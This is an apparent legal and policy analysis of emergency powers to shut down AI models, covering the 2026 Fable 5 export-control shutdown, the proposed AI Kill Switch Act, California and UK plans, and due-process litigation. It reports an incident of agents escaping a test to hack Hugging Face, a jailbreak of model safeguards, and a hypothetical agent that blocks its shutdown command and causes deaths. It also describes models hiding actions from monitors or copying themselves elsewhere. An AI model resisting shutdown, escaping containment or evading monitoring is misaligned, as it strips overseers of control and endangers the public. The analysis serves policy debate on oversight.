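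The two provisions cited in the letter also raise problems. Section 744.22 of the regulations concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries that includes China and Russia, but the order also applied to users from Britain and Canada. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of the House, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before it identifies such a technology, and what evidence there was of a military-intelligence use.

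Lawyers disagree about how serious these problems are. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view is more convincing for the ban on ordinary use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreign remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered such access.

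None of this slowed the shutdown. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated instead of suing, though it might well have won in court. In the short term, an operator facing criminal penalties has little choice but to comply, even if the order is legally doubtful. The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. The government lifted the controls a week after the company filed its complaint.

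### What changed before the models returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June, but the talks reached an impasse within two days. On 26 June, Lutnick granted the first relief in a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 at a list of approved organisations, including for their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

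The more dangerous version thus came back first. This makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model, because it could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic restored it on its own products first and promised to restore it next on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* puts their number at roughly 100.

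By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. However, the new classifier also flags harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, the new classifier probably doesn't fully explain why the government changed its mind.

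Anthropic's promises are probably the rest of the explanation. DW lists three commitments in Lutnick's letter of 30 June: to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered officials expanded early access to its most capable models, and computing power for their research. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change", but did not define which circumstances would count.

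Maldonado argues that the government should have started with a narrower measure, such as giving Anthropic a fixed period to repair the safeguards or limiting access to vetted customers. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an official who told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Even if that is true, it justifies urgency only for Fable 5, the version whose safeguards Amazon had bypassed. Mythos 5 already had a restricted list of users, so Lutnick could have included the 26 June exemption in his first letter, and network defenders would not have lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

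### A voluntary review with export controls behind it

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which took a much gentler approach. It gave agencies until 1 August to create a voluntary process in which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before release. Officials would help choose "trusted partners" for early use. The National Security Agency would develop classified tests to decide which models the process covered, and other agencies would share information about software flaws.

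The executive order does not give anyone the power to halt a model already in use. Its closest provision directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Such prosecutions punish the user after the attack and leave the model running. Perez concludes that the executive order provided no legal basis for the action against Anthropic, which rested on export law alone.

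Since June, though, developers have had a reason to treat the voluntary process as compulsory. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 in late June, under protest, at the government's request. Perez attributes the government's leverage in that case to voluntary testing agreements, not to any export order.

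Spencer Fane wrote at the end of August that the 1 August deadline had passed without a publicly confirmed process. A developer could therefore lose a model for failing to satisfy the government without knowing what the government required.

### Other powers a president might borrow

Presidents have emergency powers in several older statutes that Congress wrote for factories, foreign adversaries and telephone lines. Three of these statutes come closest to covering an AI service.

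The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In February 2026, during the dispute that led it to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The Act is meant to secure production, and its text does not let the president ban a service for being dangerous. He could try to cut off a model's computing power by allocating its data centres to defence work, but he would have to show that the defence work needed them. Showing that the model was a threat would not be enough. He can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if it is scarce and essential to defence.

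The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most US sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. The Act's text does not support stopping an American company from serving Americans.

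Even a ban on foreign users could be challenged under the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using the Act to restrict "informational materials", a category that might include a chatbot's answers. Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. If a court upheld the ban, an operator that could not identify foreign users would be in the same position as Anthropic in June.

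Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the only one of the three that expressly allows the president to shut anything down. He can close radio stations in a national emergency. The section also covers "wire communication", which means cables and related equipment and services. To shut those down, he must first proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States, and a jailbreak found by Amazon's researchers would not meet that test.

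Even in wartime, the section would be an awkward way to stop a model. It applies to facilities that carry messages, but a data centre answering a nurse's question is composing one. The transmission is better described as incidental to the computing, though the government could argue the reverse. The text much more clearly allows the president to close the cables that connect the data centre to its users. Those cables also carry other companies' traffic, so closing them could cut off the hospital's patient records and telephones along with its triage assistant.

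## Emergency shutdown powers written for AI

Commerce Secretary Lutnick had to use an export law to stop Fable 5. Lawmakers have since proposed powers designed for AI. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the most detailed proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), on 23 July 2026. California has published a plan for a state shutdown power, and a British MP has proposed one for the UK. None of these proposals is law.

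### Who would need a switch

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. A company falls under the bill if it runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through an interface or hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

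The bill would therefore cover the large model company behind the hospital's triage assistant but not the small vendor. It could also cover a cloud company that resells the model through its own interface, because coverage does not depend on who trained the model.

Under the revenue test, a new company could release an extremely capable model and stay outside the law until the year after its sales reached $500 million. A developer that only publishes weights may also be exempt, since a download is not obviously an interface or a hosted service. The Secretary could bring such developers under the law by updating the definitions, because the bill makes the way developers release weights a factor in those updates.

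Each covered company would have to be able to stop inference (running the model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. The bill does not define how shutting the technology down differs from stopping inference. Shutting it down cannot mean deleting the model, because a company that receives an order must preserve the weights.

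*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also says that companies would have to be able to throttle a system, or slow it down. The bill's text is weaker, because throttling appears only in a list of graduated measures that the Secretary must consider requiring but could reject. The list also includes disabling a single capability and moving a dependent service to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

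The Secretary must issue the mandatory rules within 90 days but has 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies might have to build the switch three months before they get any advice on building it. The Secretary must also check that a company has obeyed an order, but the text does not require anyone to test the switch beforehand.

### What counts as an incident

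The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
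- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is extremely broad, since a coding assistant that deletes files nobody asked it to delete has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The definition does not clearly distinguish this from a model that takes over a power station. The main protection against an absurd order is the requirement that any action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

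The list is also too narrow, because it does not cover dangers discovered before they cause harm. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to two events, the Fable 5 shutdown and a July breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the list would probably not have covered the Fable 5 jailbreak, because Amazon's researchers found it by testing the model and the government has not disclosed any harm that followed.

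It is less clear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach. The bill excludes whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left it, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. That reading is more sensible, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still claim the exclusion while its agents were inside another company's servers.

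### From the order to the appeal

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber-defence arm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. No judge would have to approve the order. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, confirm that it had carried out the order, and notify operators and users as far as practicable. From that notice, the vendor of the triage assistant would learn why its product had stopped working. The Secretary would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic check, and report to Congress. Perez found such duties missing from most existing AI laws.

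A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force while the Secretary decided, which could take five days, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. (Whether the government must offer a hearing before a shutdown is a separate constitutional question.)

The bill doesn't limit how long an order can last or state what a company must prove to get its model back. Boeing, by contrast, knew what it had to repair before the 737 MAX could fly again. An AI company that took three months to fix its model would miss both deadlines for challenging the order, and the bill gives it no other way to demand a decision.

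A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, in both cases after notice and a hearing. The larger fine is almost fifteen times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year, but less than a fifth of the daily revenue of one that earns $40 billion a year from its models. The larger company could afford to ignore the order for some time, although the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce it. In his letter, Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties, which a company would find much harder to treat as a business expense.

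The bill also appears to contain a drafting mistake. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is reasonable for a faulty report, but read literally, it would also excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency, as long as the company repaired it within that period.

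### California's second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. The bill reached further along the supply chain than most later American proposals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that it would also have placed obligations on compute providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

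Newsom returned to the idea two years later, signing Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026 after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. It gave state agencies until 16 November to report on whether a mandatory kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, but did not impose one.

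The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came from the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. SB 1047 would have required companies to maintain the ability to shut down their AI systems, and the report recommends that the state also be able to order a shutdown.

According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the plan would let officials issue an order if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its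 safety guidance.

The company would still be expected to act first. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain its system. This should keep the state out of most incidents, because a company usually has good reason to stop an agent that is attacking someone. But officials would need to know how long to wait before treating a slow response as a refusal, and in a fast cyberattack even an hour could be too long.

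The most useful part of the plan would require each large developer to work out a risk-containment protocol with its cloud providers for restricting access to a model, disabling its agents and halting its training. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that independent bodies would regularly test these procedures to check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. These tests, which have no equivalent in H.R. 9917, would give California a chance to find out before an emergency if a model could defeat its off switch.

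The quality of such testing depends on the testers. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The report therefore recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

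The state would also learn of incidents sooner. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. Both the current California rule and H.R. 9917 allow fifteen days, which is a long time to wait for information an emergency order depends on.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the report, also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Together with the protocols for halting training, this would let the state act on a model before any customer has used it, whereas H.R. 9917 mostly concerns technology that companies already sell. Neither proposal deals with copies outside the developer's control, and the California report acknowledges that models already running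 on independent servers are difficult to disable.

### A British power over data centres

British ministers could use export controls to keep dangerous technology from leaving the country, but those controls would not directly stop a British company from using British technology at home. To fill this gap, an MP has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Mondaq, the amendment would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system, or of a data centre running one, if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the technology had been compromised and was likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life.

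The reference to data centres gives the government someone to contact if the AI company is abroad or does not answer. But shutting down one data centre could cut off hundreds of unrelated customers. The power also would not stop British users from reaching a model hosted in an American data centre, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

### Newer bills and their prospects

H.R. 9917 was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the new Congress in January. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

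He will be better placed to do so because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto without Republican votes, and in September President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax.

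Several members of Congress are working on alternatives. On 19 November, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. It includes an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The Frontier Act, which contains a similar power, is being revised. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for third-party auditing and incident reporting, which California's plan relies on. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, released a summary of a version that would not override stricter state laws.

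Senator Bernie Sanders will try again in January to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). This would go much further than the emergency powers described here, because it would stop a whole line of development rather than one company's system.

California may act first. Legislators could begin proposing bills on 7 December, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

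### Two incidents

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Measures | Penalty for defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Proportionate action, up to full shutdown | Up to $20 million a day |
| California report | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | State officials, if the company does not act | Least restrictive measure that works | Would need legislation |
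| UK amendment | Reasonable grounds to believe a system is compromised and likely to cause grave harm | The government | Shutdown of a system or data centre | Mondaq mentions none |

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to balance its network, and the agent runs on the same model as a hospital's triage assistant. The agent begins to reroute power for a purpose nobody gave it. It blocks the engineers' shutdown command and causes a citywide blackout in which fourteen people die.

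This meets H.R. 9917's definition in at least three ways, because the agent caused more than ten deaths, pursued a goal of its own and interfered with a shutdown. The Secretary could order the model company to cut off the electricity company's access to the model, or to disable all agents built on it. Either order could leave the triage assistant running. If other agents started to misbehave, the Secretary could stop the whole model. Establishing that an AI agent had caused the blackout would be the hard part, since the first engineers to investigate would probably suspect the equipment.

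California would not need to intervene if the model company had already disconnected the agent, but officials could order the company to do so if it hesitated. Deciding when to lift the order would be harder, because the imminent danger might seem to be over as soon as the agent was offline, before anyone knew why it had acted as it did. The legislature would do better to keep an order in force until the company can explain the failure.

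The British minister would have to decide whether the agent was "compromised". In computer security, the word normally means that an outsider has broken in, which did not happen here. A court might accept a wider meaning, but it would be strange for an emergency power over AI to depend on whether a hacker was involved.

Now suppose nobody has died, but security researchers publish a prompt that makes the same model write working attack code for the controllers in water-treatment plants. Any of the model's users could copy the prompt.

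Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary could do very little, because the researchers were testing the model, the code has not damaged anything, and the model did what its user asked. If a member of the public then tried the prompt, the government might argue that the model had disobeyed its developer in a matter relating to critical infrastructure, which is one of the bill's examples of losing control. That argument would be strained, and relying on it would mean waiting for someone to attempt the attack. Officials would probably use export controls again, as they did with Fable 5.

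California's officials could act earlier, but only if they judged the catastrophe imminent. It might be imminent if criminals were already discussing the prompt, but a skilled team might also need months to turn the code into an attack. The company would also get the first chance to block the prompt. British ministers would find it easiest to justify acting, because they would need only reasonable grounds and a model whose safeguards have failed is easier to describe as compromised.

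Allowing a shutdown only after an incident protects companies from false alarms, but it doesn't protect the victims of the first incident. Allowing officials to act on predictions can prevent that incident, but requires trusting them to predict well. Bureau of AI, which advises companies on managing AI risks, complains that phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" call for judgment rather than measurement. They do, because no one can reliably measure the chance that a published prompt leads to a poisoned water supply. An exact threshold would still depend on a guess and would make that harder to see.

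Requiring stronger evidence for more drastic measures would make more sense. H.R. 9917 already partly does this, because its graduated measures are meant for cases with evidence of a "credible risk". The sponsors could let the Secretary order milder measures, such as blocking one capability, on that evidence, and keep full shutdown for incidents that have occurred. The Secretary could then require the model company to block requests for attack code while continuing to serve the hospital. Anthropic's draft bill would allow even a full halt before any harm occurs, but only with a federal judge's approval.

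### The dispute over the design

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute objects, among other things, that the government is very unlikely to be able to use the bill to deal immediately with a cyber intrusion. He has a point about speed, because the order depends on a finding about an incident that the company may take fifteen days to report. But a company that has built and maintained a switch can use it without waiting for the Secretary, so the bill could help even if the government never issues an order.

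Thierer also expects companies to do no more than the legal minimum, which he calls a "false baseline of safety". Some companies would no doubt aim for the minimum. Lieu answers that there is no minimum now, since no federal law requires the developer of a powerful model to be able to stop it. The baseline would be more misleading if companies never had to prove that their shutdown switches worked, which is a good reason to add California's independent tests to the federal bill.

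His third argument is that regulation will put American companies behind Chinese ones, as he believes happened with commercial drones. The comparison fits a licensing system better than this bill. Drone operators had to wait for approval before flying, whereas H.R. 9917 would let an AI company release a model without it. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that reliable controls would help American companies because customers would trust their products with more important work. That may be true of hospitals and banks, but it is less obvious that a switch the government can also order the company to use would reassure customers.

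The bill was probably drafted before the Hugging Face breach became public, although *Reason* also reports concerns that it is a hasty reaction to the breach. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, and OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. This timing would also explain why the bill fits the breach so badly.

H.R. 9917 partly answers Frazier and Lisa Klaassen's objection to kill-switch proposals. It gives the decision to the Secretary and names the officials to consult. For hosted models, it also mostly settles what would stop, though it should define "shut down". The objection is strongest on when a shutdown is justified, because the bill may cover a trivial act of disobedience by a coding assistant but exclude a known way to attack the water supply. California's plan has a better trigger, but the legislature still has to decide which official would give the order.

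Thierer worries most about abuse. He calls a mandatory kill switch over any information technology "extraordinarily dangerous", and *Reason* notes that Congress abandoned a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" partly because of fears for free speech. The safeguards in H.R. 9917 are modest. The Secretary must consult two other officials, but the president appoints both. Congress gets a report, but the bill exempts companies' nonpublic information from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might never see the evidence behind an order.

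The sponsors reply that the government already shuts down AI models and does it badly. They complain in their press release that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic, and Lieu promises a clear authority and process instead. H.R. 9917 would improve on a private letter that gave no reasons, because it requires a specific finding, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. But it would not repeal or limit the export powers, so an official who could not meet the bill's conditions, or did not want to explain an order to Congress, could still send an export letter.

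## Notice, hearings and court review

Officials who shut down an AI model must also comply with the Constitution, whether they use an export letter or a new law like H.R. 9917. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's or company's liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment binds states such as California in the same way. Due process usually means the government must tell a company why it is acting and let the company answer. In an emergency, the main dispute is whether the government must do this before the shutdown or can wait until afterwards.

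Due process is especially important for export orders because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge a federal agency's reasoning. In June, Anthropic could have argued in court that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not merely that its reasoning was poor.

### When the government may act first

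In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped a man's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed how much he stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake that a better one would prevent, and how much the better procedure would burden the public. It ruled for the government because medical reports were fairly reliable evidence and the man could recover his benefits if he won a later hearing.

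The Court had long allowed faster action against dangerous goods. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The warehouse argued that the poultry would keep in cold storage for three months, so there was plenty of time for a hearing. The Court held that the city could destroy the food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and win damages if the poultry had been fit to eat.

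In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the Court voted five to four to uphold a Massachusetts law that suspended a driver's licence for 90 days if the driver refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. The Court reasoned that a mistake was unlikely because a police officer had witnessed the refusal, and that the driver could get a hearing as soon as he handed in his licence.

A hearing held after the government acts must still come soon enough to be useful. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but ruled against the state because he could have served the whole suspension before anyone reviewed it.

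### What the company has to lose

Due process protects only interests that the law already recognises. A company usually cannot lose a licence it holds without some process, but it often has no right to a licence it merely hopes to get. The Supreme Court similarly held in the early 1970s that a teacher on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university did not renew it. It also held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured clergyman's driving licence after an accident without first considering whether he might have been at fault.

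Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a system in which the government would have to approve AI models before companies trained or released them. They consider the due process concerns negligible, but advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. Their view of the concerns is more convincing before approval than after it. Suppose the triage assistant has a one-year certificate of the kind Saparning proposes, and the vendor has relied on it to sign up hospitals. Because the vendor now has something to lose, the authority must give it a hearing before revoking the certificate, or soon afterwards in an emergency.

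A legislature could shorten the certificate's term or allow suspension on more grounds. But under *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), once it grants an entitlement, it cannot decide how little process is enough to take it away. So while licensing gives the government a quicker way to stop a system, it also gives the operator a firmer right to be heard.

Anthropic had no licence for Fable 5, so it would have had to base any claim to a protected interest on its customer contracts or its reputation. Damage to reputation alone is not enough, but under the "stigma-plus" rule a company has a protected interest if the government both disgraces it and takes away a legal right. Publicly treating a company's product as a national security threat while barring the company from serving customers would probably qualify.

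The hospital has a much weaker claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing before the government stopped paying for care at their home, even though many would have to move. The government had acted against the home, and the residents were harmed only indirectly. If the government shut down the model behind the triage assistant, the hospital and the vendor would probably also have no constitutional right to a hearing beforehand, even if they suffered more than the model company.

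### Weighing an AI shutdown

Even a short shutdown can cost a company a great deal, because customers may leave for good. Winning its case generally does not entitle the company to recover lost profits from the federal government, whereas Eldridge could have collected his missed benefits if he had won. (Whether the Takings Clause requires payment is a separate question.) These losses grow with time, so the government needs a better justification for a three-week shutdown than for a two-day one.

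The risk of a mistake is also far greater than with a breath test. Officials assessing a jailbreak have to judge whether it gives attackers anything that other models don't. Anthropic raised this point on the evening of the June order, but its tests of eight other models took two weeks, so a hearing that afternoon could not have settled the question. But if officials had given Anthropic a one-page summary of the evidence and a few hours to reply, they would have learned what was in dispute. They could then have asked CAISI, the government's evaluators, to try the same prompts on another model.

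The government's interest in acting without notice is strongest when an attack is under way or anyone can copy the dangerous prompt. Notice can also make things worse. Courts let the Treasury freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning because the group would otherwise move it, and a dishonest operator could similarly copy its model's weights abroad. Officials will find it harder to claim they had no time to give notice if they have known about the danger since the day before and have spent hours on the phone with the company.

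On this balance, a court would probably have accepted the June order for the first few days. By the third week, the order would have been harder to defend, because Lutnick's letter reportedly gave no reasons and Anthropic had only negotiations with the officials who had ordered the shutdown. BIS lets companies appeal many of its decisions, but an appeal would have gone to Kessler, whose bureau had sent the letter.

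H.R. 9917 would be better because it provides for court review. But the Secretary could refuse to reconsider by not responding, so the company might reach court before any official has answered its evidence.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Two courts applied these rules to Anthropic in 2026, in a dispute that began before Fable 5 existed. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

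The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. At 3:47 p.m. that day, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

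On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic (2026) states in its court brief that it did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March, ten days after it sued. Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Congress sends challenges under one of the statutes directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Mondaq, *Two Courts, Two Postures*, 2026). In both, it argued that the Pentagon had misread the law, denied it a hearing and punished it for its speech.

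| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal purchasing |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Hearing | The Pentagon had to offer one first | Review afterwards was enough |
| Speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The Pentagon acted over a contract dispute |
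| Result | The judge set aside the designation and blocked the wider bans | The exclusion from Defense Department work stands |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that a hearing could have corrected a basic error by officials, who believed that Anthropic had a kill switch for Claude. The Pentagon's four-page memorandum mainly warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could do neither, and the government did not dispute it. The Pentagon tests each model before deploying it, and Anthropic cannot access the model after that.

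The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude simply by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. Under the purchasing statute, a supplier normally has 30 days to respond, but an agency can act first when an "urgent national security interest" requires it, and Hegseth had found that one did.

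His finding is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's later decision to allow 180 days for removing Claude from its systems. The department could reply that it needed to immediately stop new projects from depending on Claude. Still, if it could keep using Claude for six months, it could probably have waited a few days for an answer.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons later. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full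 court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion remains in force. Lin's injunction against the other measures does too, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* noted in October.

### What a purchasing case can show

The Pentagon case doesn't settle what process a shutdown requires, because a government has far more freedom to choose its suppliers than to close a business. Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the Washington ruling did not even bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. An operator that loses every customer has a stronger claim to a hearing, though the danger that justifies a shutdown may also be more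 urgent.

The Washington ruling nevertheless matters more for future shutdowns. H.R. 9917 would send companies to the same appeals court, whose judges have now accepted a fairly weak showing of urgency. Lin's decision does not bind other courts.

The two lawsuits also show that the timing of court review is unpredictable. Anthropic filed both on 9 March, and Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures 17 days later. In Washington, the judges refused in April to pause the designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They took 200 days to decide. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 19 days, so a similar order may end long before a court rules on a company's challenge to it.

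The Washington ruling also creates a conflict with kill-switch laws. National Law Review warns that a software supplier could now count as a supply-chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay. H.R. 9917 would require large AI companies to be able to cut off customers, so a company that complied could lose its defence work under another law.

### When a shutdown restricts speech

A model company could also object that a shutdown violates the First Amendment. The court would first have to decide whether the order restricts anybody's speech. Mark and Scher conclude that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also conclude that it protects text people create with a model but gives the model itself no rights. On that view, Anthropic might have no First Amendment right to publish its weights, but its customers could still object that they had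 lost a tool for writing.

The law is unsettled on whether software is protected speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, challenged the government's demand that he get an export licence before publishing it. A trial court and an appeals panel agreed that his code was speech, but the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion and the Supreme Court never heard the case. The panel had expressly left open whether object code, the version that machines run, is protected. Mark and Scher say that the appeals court rejected that protection, which overstates the legal support for the government's position.

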